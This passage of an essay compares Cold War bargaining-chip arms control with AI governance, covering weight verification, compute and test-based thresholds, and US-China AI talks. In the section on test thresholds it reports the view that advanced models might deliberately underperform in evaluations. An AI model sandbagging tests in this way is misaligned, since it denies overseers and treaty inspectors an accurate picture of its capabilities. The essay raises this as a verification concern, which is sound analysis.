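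Elections add to the problem because they interrupt talks more than production. Miller estimated that each new administration lost about a year reviewing policy, and that election campaigns could bring the total to two bad years in every four. Contractors keep working during those years. Between 1971 and 1980, the decade of SALT, the number of deployed American warheads doubled and the Soviet number tripled.

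### Eight programmes compared

The table compares the main American cases. Military demand and domestic opposition changed over time, and the entries for them are judgements. The know-how survived in every case, so the last column covers only the item and the programme.

| Programme | Stage when the main decision came | Military demand | Opposition at home | Serious offer to exchange it | Deadline | Comparable Soviet system | Verification | Outcome |
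|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | One site nearly built | Moderate | Very strong | Yes | None | Yes, around Moscow | Easy | Item limited, then closed; programme cut back to research |
| Euromissiles | Deployment under way | Moderate | Weak in Congress, strong in Europe | Yes, in public | 1983 | Yes, the SS-20 | Hard without inspectors | Item destroyed; programme ended until 2019 |
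| Binary chemical weapons | First shells made | Moderate | Very strong | Yes | None | Yes, a larger stockpile | Hard without inspectors | Item destroyed; programme ended |
| Multiple warheads | Flight tests | Strong | Wide support for a ban, not for cutting funds | No | None | Not until 1973 | Easy until testing ended | Item and programme kept |
| Air- and sea-launched cruise missiles | Development | Weak, then strong | Weak | Limits only | Some limits due to end in 1981 | Yes, at sea | Hard | Air-launched missile kept; nuclear Tomahawk retired, with a successor in development |
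| B-1 | Prototypes | Strong | Strong | No | None | Partly | Easy | Item cancelled, then built; programme revived |
| MX | 50 deployed | Strong, then weak | Strong | Yes, from 1992 | None | Yes, the SS-18 | Easy | Item retired without the exchange; programme ended |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | Research | Weak, but the president wanted it | Moderate | No; Reagan refused one | None | Partly | Easy in space, hard in the laboratory | No item; programme kept under new names |

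How much the military wanted a programme predicts fairly well whether it survived. The army wanted missile defences and binary shells, but no service had made any of the three programmes that the United States traded away central to its future plans. The MX also fits this pattern, because the United States agreed to give it up in START II only after the Pentagon had largely lost interest. The main exception is the Strategic Defense Initiative, which survived because the president wanted it, even though the services feared it would take money from their other programmes.

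A programme also seemed easier to trade away when the Soviet Union had a comparable system, because each side could give up something similar and explain the exchange at home. When Nixon decided against a serious offer on multiple warheads, the Soviet Union had none to give up, and a ban would have ended the US lead. By the time the Soviet Union had multiple warheads to trade, both sides had large programmes and verification was harder.

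Every completed trade involved a serious offer, almost by definition, so the timing of the offers is more informative. NATO made its offer on the day it announced the Euromissiles, before the programme had gained most of its supporters, and Reagan's more ambitious version was still on the record when Moscow accepted it. Cooper is right to give this case the most space, since it is the only one of the eight that combined a public offer, a fixed deployment date and a clear Soviet counterpart.

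Deadlines can also protect a programme. The SALT II limits on mobile ICBMs and certain cruise missiles were to last only until 1981, before the United States was ready to deploy the weapons they covered. Its first ground-launched cruise missiles reached Europe in 1983, and the MX entered service in 1986. Developers could therefore keep working while the limits applied, and the American services could wait for them to expire. NATO's deadline, by contrast, put pressure on Moscow to negotiate before deployment began.

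There is no clear relation between how easy a weapon is to verify and whether its programme stays. The B-1 and the MX were among the easiest weapons to count. Chemical shells and cruise missiles were among the hardest, but the United States and the Soviet Union still agreed to eliminate some of them once Gorbachev accepted inspectors.

These cases do not fit the usual advice to trade a weapon early in its development. None of the three traded programmes was in early development when it was traded, while multiple warheads, cruise missiles and the Strategic Defense Initiative all survived offers or proposals made before deployment. One explanation is that a rival will not concede much for a weapon that may never work. Another is that supporters often defend a weapon as a bargaining chip when its production funding is in trouble, so few bargaining chips are in early development. Neither explanation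 rules out early trades, but these cases include no example of one.

### Was opposition at home the key?

The columnist in The Christian Science Monitor noticed in 1982 that missile defence, the only bargaining chip the United States had traded away, had also faced extraordinarily strong opposition in Congress and among the public. He concluded that Congress could best encourage a ban on new land-based missiles with multiple warheads by refusing to fund the MX.

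The coincidence is weak evidence by itself. Suppose there were six bargaining chips by 1982: missile defence, multiple warheads, the Trident, the B-1, the cruise missile and the MX. If the United States had picked one at random to trade, it would have had a one-in-six chance of picking the most strongly opposed. And if the columnist was right that calling a weapon a bargaining chip is a sign that it is in trouble, most chips will have strong opponents, whatever happens to them later.

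The claim had some scholarly parallels. Bresler and Gray (1977), in *The bargaining chip and SALT*, had examined the use of bargaining chips in the talks, and *Salt I* cited their article a year later. Both studies had as little evidence to draw on as the column. When Bresler and Gray published in the spring of 1977, missile defence was the only major trade available to study, and Carter had not yet cancelled the B-1.

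Opposition seems to matter more when it threatens a programme's funding. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both superpowers to suspend deployment of new offensive and defensive strategic weapons, with missiles carrying multiple warheads chiefly in mind. Nixon could ignore the resolution because it was only advice and took no money from the programme, and the first of these missiles entered service two months later. The Safeguard missile defence system never faced a majority that large, but its opponents nearly took away the money Nixon needed to build it.

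Later cases give the columnist mixed support. Binary chemical weapons fit his pattern, since Bush twice broke tied votes to save them and later traded them away. The Euromissiles do not, because the strongest opposition came from European protesters, who could not cut the American budget. Powerful opponents in Congress helped to cancel the B-1 and limit the MX to 50 missiles, but Moscow gave nothing in return for either. Across all eight cases, domestic opposition better explains why a programme shrank than why the United States received something for it.

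Opposition also changes with public opinion. *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance* (Platt, 1982) reports that only 8 percent of Americans wanted higher defence spending in 1969, the year Safeguard nearly lost its funds. By 1981, when Reagan revived the B-1, 51 percent thought the country was spending too little. The bomber had changed much less than public opinion since its cancellation four years earlier. A government that stops a weapon because the weapon is unpopular may therefore revive it when voters become more worried.

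Platt's figures on SALT II show how quickly public support for a treaty can fall. In polls from 1977 to 1979, between 67 and 80 percent of Americans supported an agreement in principle. But support for the actual treaty fell from 72 percent in April 1979 to 43 percent that September, according to NBC News and the Associated Press. Platt blames the Carter administration for presenting the treaty as a modest step, which drew attention to its shortcomings. Soviet behaviour also mattered, but support had already fallen before the invasion of Afghanistan.

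The columnist's advice about the MX doesn't follow from his example. Before the ABM Treaty, Congress nearly refused to fund Safeguard but then paid for part of it, and the administration bargained with what it had. If the Senate had cut off deployment in 1969, Moscow might still have wanted a treaty, but it would have had less reason to offer a missile freeze in return. If anything helped, it was opposition strong enough to make Nixon willing to trade the system away but not quite strong enough to leave him with nothing to trade, and it is difficult for a legislature to aim for that level of opposition.

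### What this history cannot settle

Eight cases are too few to separate the causes. The table has seven conditions, which would allow 128 combinations even if each could only be present or absent. The cases also affected one another, so they amount to fewer than eight separate experiments. The cruise missile became more important because Carter cancelled the B-1, and the MX was partly a response to the Soviet warheads that followed America's own.

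The record also leaves out weapons that never got past research, because nobody wrote much about them. If officials dropped some of these after informal exchanges, the record understates how often leverage worked. It could also overstate this if, as Woolf warned, people credit earlier spending with producing a treaty only in hindsight.

The hardest problem is knowing what would have happened without the negotiations. The air force wanted a new bomber before, during and after SALT, so the B-1's survival is weak evidence about the dangers of bargaining chips. The cruise missile is better evidence, because its original sponsors had negotiations in mind and its main military uses came later. But its engines and guidance systems were improving so quickly that the Pentagon might have wanted it within a few years anyway.

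Hayes writes that at the Washington Naval Conference of 1922, Britain mostly scrapped large ships that new technology had made obsolete, and Japan accepted a ceiling well above its existing fleet. He saw this as an exchange of bargaining chips that nobody valued very much. The United States gave up unfinished battlecruisers, but the treaty let it convert two of them into the aircraft carriers Lexington and Saratoga. These ships gave the navy its first experience with large carriers, which soon mattered more than the ships it had traded away.

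The Soviet side is harder to study. Miller wrote in 1984 that little was known about the politics of arms control in Moscow. He mentions a private Soviet claim that Brezhnev had "spilled political blood" to get the Vladivostok agreement past his colleagues. The claim may have been true, but Soviet officials made it to the Carter administration, which wanted to change the agreement's terms, so they had a reason to exaggerate.

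Trachtenberg cites estimates that the Soviet Union had about 2,500 strategic nuclear weapons in 1972 and more than 10,000 by the late 1980s. He takes this as evidence that American restraint on missile defence did not slow the Soviet build-up. The figures support him on that point, but they do not show whether Moscow regarded any of the weapons as tradeable. The Soviet Union had no contested budget votes, and its officials did not publicly defend missiles as bargaining chips, so filling in several columns of the table for Soviet programmes would be guesswork.

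Historical research since 1991 suggests that a programme can become entrenched without elections or private contractors. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Secrecy protected it from the kind of opposition that nearly stopped Safeguard. But a Soviet leader could overrule his generals more easily than an American president could overrule the Senate. In 1987 Gorbachev gave up the SS-23, a new short-range missile that his military said fell below the INF Treaty's range limit, and many officers resented the decision for years.

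In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, used Soviet documents to study the Soviet response to Reagan's missile defence plan, the Strategic Defense Initiative. He found that Moscow soon identified ways to avoid matching the American programme and concentrated on missiles and anti-satellite weapons that could defeat it. Russia was still working on some of these projects decades after the Initiative had ended.

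## What changes when the capability is software

Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors counted Pershing II missiles and watched the United States destroy them. Inspectors could not count copies of a model's weights in the same way. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each fills about a terabyte, so a copy fits on an ordinary hard drive. An inspector could watch a laboratory wipe its drives and still not know whether copies remained elsewhere.

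### Weights, know-how and clusters

While AI is improving quickly, a hidden copy of a model loses value as newer models overtake it. If an agreement stopped development, the copy would keep its value for as long as the agreement lasted, so a party would gain most from keeping one when everyone else had complied.

The holder of a hidden copy still needs chips to run it, though far fewer than the developer used to train it. That need is shrinking as small models improve. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year.

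Know-how survived in all eight of the American cases, and AI know-how probably spreads more easily than missile know-how. Researchers publish many of their methods and move between laboratories, and anyone with access to their training code can copy some of what they know. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning some research into algorithms as well as large training runs, with the ban enforced partly through interviews and whistleblowers. These methods might expose a secret project but could not remove what a researcher already knows.

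The computing cluster is the part of an AI programme that most resembles a weapon. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes it as a physical industrial installation. It contains thousands of advanced chips, draws a lot of power, needs cooling and depends on a concentrated semiconductor industry. Governments can therefore find large clusters and keep track of the chips, much as they counted missile silos.

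A cluster that stops training new models can still run old ones for customers. An agreement could therefore end a training programme without closing any buildings, and the owner could resume training quickly if the agreement failed. The United States kept Safeguard's largest radar for early warning, but that radar was of little use for missile defence without interceptors. An AI cluster kept for running models would still be useful for training them.

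In *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025), Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that traditional arms control will apply to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI as capable as people across most tasks. She argues that arms control has relied on tests, quantities or uses that other countries could observe, and that information technologies have been subject, at best, to informal arrangements. The second claim is slightly too strong, since the International Telecommunication Union, one of her examples, administers binding radio regulations, though these allocate frequencies and do not limit military capability. Her objection is persuasive for model weights and know-how, but much less so for computing clusters.

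### A short lead and a programme that cannot stop

AI models lose their lead quickly. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models took the lead between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each, and none kept it for 100 days. Some of them led by less than the margin of error, so a stricter count would show somewhat longer leads.

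The SALT I talks lasted about two and a half years. If a new model took the lead every seven weeks, about 18 would do so during a negotiation of that length. The MX missile, by contrast, entered service in 1986 and still had bargaining value with Russian negotiators in 1993.

Competitors can also soon download something similar, because some developers publish their models' weights. Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026 the best of these open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, or six months if catching up means scoring strictly higher than the closed model. An earlier study covering 2023 to October 2025 found an average gap of three months.

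The true gap between open and closed models may be larger than public benchmarks show, because developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily to public tests and closed laboratories do not always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models* suggests that these benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by six to seven months on cyber capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for a model released that June, down from six to ten months for earlier models. Even the larger estimates are well under a year.

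This affects the rival's best offer, which in the earlier bargaining model depends partly on H, the harm the rival expects from the finished system. Suppose an AI model does the rival 2 units of harm a month until the rival catches up, which takes seven months. H is 14 on the day of release, 4 after five months and zero after seven. A rival that can draw out the talks for most of a year therefore has little reason to offer anything for that AI model.

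Stopping future models may still be worthwhile. The leverage then comes from the laboratory's ability to keep producing them, so the laboratory has to keep working. A long pause, even as a gesture of goodwill, would let rivals catch up and leave the builder with less to offer. The programme can therefore persist for years even though each of its models is soon obsolete.

A country can hold a lead longer than any one of its models can. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Cooper's version of leverage, in which a rival worries about the builder's general ability to keep up, fits this situation better than a trade for any particular system.

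The fast turnover also makes a successor system a weaker sign of entrenchment. AI laboratories release new models every few months whether or not anyone intends to trade the programme away, so a new model is little evidence of intent. Better evidence would have to come from something else, such as a dated offer or a plan for stopping.

A model that has lost the lead can still be dangerous. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's October 2026 comparison of cyber capabilities. Epoch AI also reported that the model could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded, so a model like this is almost worthless as a bargaining chip, even though the risk remains.

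### When customers pay for the leverage

The builder's minimum in the earlier model is V − c + P, where V is the value of the finished system, c is the cost still to be paid, and P is the political damage from cancelling. Customers' payments change this minimum, and can count either as part of V or as a reduction in c, but not both. If they count as a reduction in c and exceed the remaining costs, c becomes negative.

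In the midway example, c was 2 and the builder needed at least 9. If customers will now pay 5, the net cost falls to −3 and the builder's minimum rises to 14. The rival never offers more than 12, even when it is certain that the builder will finish, so the revenue prevents a deal that the two sides could have made once the rival was convinced.

Revenue therefore strengthens one of the two beliefs that a bargaining chip depends on and weakens the other. A rival can easily believe that a company will finish a product its customers want, so the builder has less need to bluff. But the same demand gives the rival good reason to doubt that the builder will stop.

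The company earns the money from a commercial AI programme, but the government negotiates over it. A president could give up Safeguard because the government owned it. To give up a commercial AI programme, a government would have to compensate the company, which would offset part of the concession it receives in return, or force the company to stop, which would raise P. Even a government that places only modest value on the capability could therefore decide that the trade is not worth making.

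Private funding also lets a capability continue when the legislature does nothing. Safeguard needed money from Congress every year, so its opponents only had to prevent a majority for that money. A laboratory funded by customers and investors needs no appropriation. Congress could still stop it by law, but opponents would have to assemble a majority and probably win over the president as well.

Some AI programmes are less secure. A laboratory that spends more than it earns has a positive c and depends on investors, who might withdraw because of a recession or a competitor's better product, regardless of how the talks are going. The rival would then get what it wanted without conceding anything, as Moscow did when Congress closed the North Dakota site.

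### Telling a forbidden use from a permitted one

Almost every technology with a military use also has a civilian one. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that this overlap obstructs agreements in two ways. When outsiders can't easily tell a military use from a civilian one (low distinguishability), a country needs more information to catch cheating. When a technology is widely used across the armed forces and the economy (high integration), an inspector who comes to check one thing is likely to see many others.

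The authors examined 24 military technologies and sorted them by these two properties. The table gives examples of each combination.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles from 1970: agreements faced few information problems | Warships and aircraft: agreements relied on spying or limited inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: countries accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and modern drones: agreements almost never emerged |

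Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". Inspections intrusive enough to detect cheating there would also reveal too much other information. Nuclear technology avoids the problem because an inspector in a uranium plant learns little about a country's tanks or ordinary factories.

Distinguishability here refers only to telling military uses from civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe classify cruise missiles as easy to distinguish because they are not easily mistaken for civilian products. Limits on them were hard to verify for other reasons, including the missiles' small size and mobility.

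Distinguishability can be judged by a technology's physical properties, how it is developed, how it is deployed and how quickly it can be converted to military use. AI models are hard to distinguish on all four criteria. A file of weights has no physical features that reveal its purpose. The same training run can produce a model that both writes business software and finds weaknesses in an enemy's network. Outsiders cannot see what the model is doing on a server, and a user can switch it from one task to the other by typing a new instruction.

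Integration depends on how pervasive a technology is and how much each additional use costs. AI is spreading through offices and armed forces, and another copy costs almost nothing. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect AI to fall into the dead zone, where limits on military systems would face insurmountable problems. They suggest governments may do better to regulate behaviour than capabilities, although a country could then respond only after the damage was done.

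Some bans already focus on purpose. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite the successful ban on blinding lasers, which prohibits lasers designed to blind people but doesn't limit a laser's power. A government could comply with a similar rule about AI behaviour while keeping every model and cluster, so it would give up none of the capability it had built as a bargaining chip.

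Vaynman and Volpe's evidence is less discouraging for clusters than for models. They excluded technologies that can only be components of a weapon, including microprocessors, so their cases do not test an agreement to limit chips. They note that most of the excluded technologies are widely used, that their military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and that no agreement limits them, but add that governments had little to gain from limiting them. Governments would have more to gain from limiting large clusters if they came to see them as a serious danger.

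The effect of technology is also difficult to isolate from other causes. Vaynman and Volpe say the American proposal for a missile freeze in 1964 failed largely because long-range missiles still resembled rockets for launching satellites. The National Academies blamed Moscow's refusal to be locked into inferiority. Both explanations could be right, and the Soviet Union might have refused even if its missiles had been easy to identify.

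Daley places AI clusters between missiles and biotechnology. They are large and fixed like silos, but one cluster may serve academic research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and the armed forces. Lamberth and Scharre also see limits on hardware as one possible way to verify an agreement on military AI. They add that weapons can be easier to ban before armed forces rely on them. The cruise missile became harder to trade away for this reason, and so may AI, with far more users relying on it.

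### Monitoring that gives away secrets

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that arms control is uncommon not only because governments fear cheating, but also because the monitoring needed to catch it can reveal information that the other side could use in a war or an arms race. Governments therefore usually refuse to let inspectors see everything. If no level of monitoring reveals enough to catch cheating without revealing too much, there can be no agreement.

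Their mathematical model includes a condition for when a country will honour an agreement without admitting inspectors. Leaving out a discount for future payoffs, it is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

In each period, λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the cheater can lose if the agreement collapses, G is what it gains if it succeeds, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the expected punishment and the right side is the temptation.

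Suppose that S is 10, G is 30, λ is 0.2 and k is 1. The country will comply if the chance of detection is at least 37.5 percent. Now suppose that cheating costs nothing (k = 0) and succeeds 30 percent of the time (λ = 0.3). These values might fit hiding a copy of a model's weights better than building a secret missile. If S and G stay the same, the required chance of detection rises to about 86 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an agreement about software may need much better monitoring than one about missiles.

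However, states may not accept better monitoring. After the First World War, Britain opposed inspections of its armed forces partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers limited battleships instead, because spies could easily see them being built and nobody needed to admit inspectors. In the INF talks, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. Part of the solution was a sensor at one Soviet factory that could identify banned missiles as they left but did not reveal the details of permitted ones.

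Coe and Vaynman also found that a government may refuse inspections even when it has nothing illegal to hide. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed visits to presidential sites because inspectors might learn how to get past Saddam Hussein's bodyguards. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. An AI laboratory that refuses to open its cluster may likewise be protecting commercial or military secrets, and a rival would have difficulty telling whether it was doing that or hiding a forbidden training run.

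The paper's claim that domestic politics obstructs arms control only because monitoring exposes secrets is too strong. Satellites could monitor compliance with SALT I without inspectors, but Laird and the Joint Chiefs still made their support depend on new weapons. Solving the monitoring problem would not have removed that demand.

Daley applies their argument to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare any training run above a set amount of compute and let the other monitor it. To check a declaration, a monitor might want to know how many chips the training cluster has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are calculating. The monitor could then also learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

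According to Daley, better monitoring can make agreement harder. AI can help a monitor find a forbidden run, but it can also extract secrets from data that looked harmless when the laboratory handed it over. The laboratory then restricts what it shares, which leaves the monitor less certain. Opponents of the agreement point to the uncertainty and demand more access, which makes the laboratory worry more about spying. He acknowledges that nobody has shown a monitor could reliably separate evidence of compliance from a cluster's secrets.

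Some of that uncertainty would be political. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that each figure reflected how much risk a government was prepared to accept, not a technical calculation. Underground tests were the hardest to detect, and Kennedy's treaty went on to allow them.

Daley uses nuclear history to study verification methods. He calls the analogy with AI "methodological, not strategic", because some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting rough equality and mutual vulnerability. An AI race might give the winner a lasting monopoly. A country that expected to win would then have little reason to accept even an early-warning system.

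This matters for leverage because Cooper's theory also assumes that each side thinks superiority is out of reach. The short leads Epoch has measured suggest that it usually has been so far. But they do not rule out a future system that speeds up AI research enough to give its owner superiority. A government that expects such a system may prefer to keep racing, whatever concession its rival offers.

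Daley's imagined agreement would not force anyone to give up a capability, either. It would provide warning and might make competition safer, but it is designed to let both programmes continue developing.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a limit or reporting trigger based on the number of operations used to train a model. The table compares the thresholds already in three laws with the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose.

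| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The developer must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The developer must publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. |
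| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have similar duties. |
| Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty | 10^22 and 10^24 | Authorities approve and monitor runs above the lower figure. Runs above the higher one are banned. |

None of the three laws limits how large a model a developer can train, provided the developer meets the requirements. A treaty that used the same figures as limits would be far more demanding, even though its wording might look similar.

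Compute has advantages as something to limit because a large training run needs many chips and a lot of power, and it leaves evidence before the model is finished. The timing matters because, as Daley notes, discovering a forbidden run after someone has copied the model provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

Training compute is a much less reliable guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI's GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10^25 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro used 9.7 × 10^24. Their scores on the capabilities index were 147, 150 and 150, too close to rank with confidence. Yet Grok 4 is above all the legal thresholds, GPT-5 is above only the European one, and V4 Pro is just below that. Epoch describes its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, and a small error in its estimate for V4 Pro could put that model on the wrong side of the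 European threshold.

Negotiating a ceiling can also encourage a build-up. Suppose two countries each have 100,000 advanced chips and expect to freeze their holdings in a year. If only one buys another 50,000, the freeze will leave the other with two-thirds as many. Both therefore have a reason to buy, and they may end up with 150,000 each and no advantage for either. The Soviet Union likewise built up its forces before it accepted the SALT I freeze.

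A fixed limit on training runs avoids part of this problem, because buying more chips does not raise the limit. But Scher and colleagues would allow people to keep using existing AI systems, so a laboratory that expected such a treaty would want to finish its largest run before the limit took effect. Negotiators could also set the limit so high that nobody would have to change their plans, as they did at Vladivostok.

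Even a well-chosen ceiling on training compute becomes weaker as training methods improve, because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then after one year a run of 10^26 FLOP can produce a model that now takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and after two years one that now takes 9 × 10^26.

| Yearly improvement | What a 10^26 cap allows after two years, in today's FLOP | Cap needed after two years to hold capability steady |
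|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 9 × 10^26 | About 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Sixfold | 3.6 × 10^27 | About 2.8 × 10^24 |

At the threefold rate, it takes just over two years for a run at the European threshold to match one that now needs ten times as much compute. At the sixfold rate, it takes about 15 months.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold improvement each year. Their range was five to 14 months. At those rates, after two years a cap of 10^26 could allow performance that now takes about three to 28 times as much compute. Their data covered language models up to 2023, and the rate may have changed since.

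More recent comparisons can suggest faster progress. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched GPT-5's score about eight months later with roughly a seventh of the compute. But both compute figures are estimates, and a follower can learn from the leader's published methods and even from its model's answers. The comparison may therefore be a better measure of how little compute it takes to catch up than of how quickly the frontier is becoming more efficient.

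A ceiling might itself slow these improvements if researchers need large experiments to discover and test better methods. It would not stop them altogether, so Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as compute. The European law is milder and lets the Commission change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Under a treaty, the parties would have to bargain again over each reduction in the ceiling, because it would ban something they had been allowed to do.

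A training limit also does not cover what happens after training. Some models solve harder problems when they use more compute to answer a question, so their owners can gain new capabilities without another training run. A monitor that counts only training compute would not detect this.

### Thresholds based on tests

An evaluation threshold is a limit or trigger based on what a model can do in specified tests. It avoids some of these problems because it measures capability directly. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, it does not matter how efficiently its developer trained it.

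The result depends heavily on the test. On AISI's short cyber tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February 2026. On longer exercises, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. If a treaty set its limit at the level of one of these Claude models, GLM-5.2 could therefore exceed the limit on one test and fall below it on another.

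Who runs the test also matters, because a developer and its government both have an interest in the result. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also evaluated GLM-5.2. It found that the model probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly weaker than the best closed American models. CAISI could examine GLM-5.2 because its weights were public. To test a closed Chinese model, it would need the developer's permission or Beijing's cooperation.

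Testing a rival's closed model would recreate the monitoring problem for both sides. The owner would have to give foreign testers enough access to learn about the system. The testers would have to reveal their questions, and questions about weapons or cyberattacks could expose what their government knows. If the owner saw the questions in advance, it could train the model to fail them.

A government that wanted to use the model as leverage would want a high score to convince its rival that the capability was worth a concession, but a low score when inspectors came to enforce a limit. Dumbacher adds that advanced models might deliberately underperform in tests, so a low score would need careful checking even if the government were honest.

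Tests also come late. A developer can run them during training, but a model may reach a threshold only near the end of training or after later improvements. By then the weights exist and someone may have copied them. Compute thresholds are therefore better than evaluation thresholds for warning that a powerful model may be coming, but worse for deciding whether it exceeds the limit.

As models improve, tests become saturated, which means the best models all score too highly for the tests to distinguish between them. The top score on an Epoch AI test of reasoning about furniture assembly rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that the institute had added nine benchmarks to its collection in one month and another 13 since. The institute was expanding its coverage as well as keeping up with better models, but a treaty with a fixed set of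 tests would soon be out of date.

The capabilities index reduces the problem of saturation by combining many tests. But Epoch recalculates the index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift old scores slightly. That is harmless in research, but in a treaty it could put an unchanged model over the limit. The INF Treaty's limit stayed at 500 kilometres from 1987 to 2019, and Washington and Moscow still could not agree whether a Russian missile exceeded it.

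## AI capabilities now defended as leverage: national leads, chip controls and company positions

People who claim to have leverage in AI point to things they wanted anyway: an American lead over China, control over who can buy the best chips, or a laboratory's place among the leading developers. They rarely describe these as built to be given up. The US government has traded away some export controls, but there is no public record of anyone trading away a national lead, a model or a company's position at the frontier.

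### An American lead over China

In May 2026, as Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, Mark Beall argued in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that the United States could now get an agreement on AI. Beall was the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy and now runs the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He wrote that the first American talks with China on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, had produced nothing "because there was no leverage". He argued that the United States now had leverage, mainly because it controlled inputs that China needed to reach the frontier.

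Beall proposed what he called a competition floor, which would not require the United States to give up any of that control. Above the floor, the United States would compete without restraint and tighten its export controls. Below it, the two governments would coordinate on AI as a weapon and on AI that escapes human control. He asked the presidents for one sentence acknowledging shared risk and an official on each side to work out the rest. The United States would have kept its whole lead even if China had agreed to all of this, so the lead was pressure to get China to talk rather than a bargaining chip in the sense used here.

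The pressure may not have been needed. Beall also argued that the shared threat would hold an agreement together even without trust, and he reported that the Chinese advisers and officials he met were already asking to move the conversation from competition to managing risk. Either American restrictions or the danger itself may have prompted that request. The Biden years also produced somewhat more than he suggests. Six months after the Geneva talks, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

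*America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) had urged Trump a year earlier to strike an AI deal with China, warning that unchecked escalation by either country could undermine global security. That argument does not depend on America having the stronger bargaining position, so it would still apply if the American lead disappeared.

The main objection is that a country in the lead has less reason to hold back. Trump stated it most clearly after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, when he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead, and "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the lead at a year or more, whereas Epoch AI measured an average of seven months.

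His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave another reason for keeping the American laboratories' lead. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A government that relies on its lead for defence will want a very large concession before it gives up any of it. On Cooper's theory, a leader that still thinks it can win has no reason to trade away its lead.

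Critics also expect China to cheat. Beall concedes that Chinese companies steal chips and copy American models by training their own on those models' answers, a practice known as distillation. He replies that a dangerous Chinese system threatens Beijing as well as Washington. His reply is good for AI that escapes control, which neither government wants. It is much weaker for AI used as a weapon, because a government may want the capability it has promised to restrain.

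### What the talks with China cover

The September summit produced a channel for communicating about serious incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House called "super intelligence" at Trump's insistence. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel, what information each side would share or when the channel would open.

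Bessent described the agenda on 10 November, a week before he left for China. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He presented the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings and warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

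Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He said at one point that the agreement covered "any military decisions", and at another that it meant no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The second version leaves out the many small decisions armed forces make that software could speed up. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, so there is no text to show which version the presidents meant.

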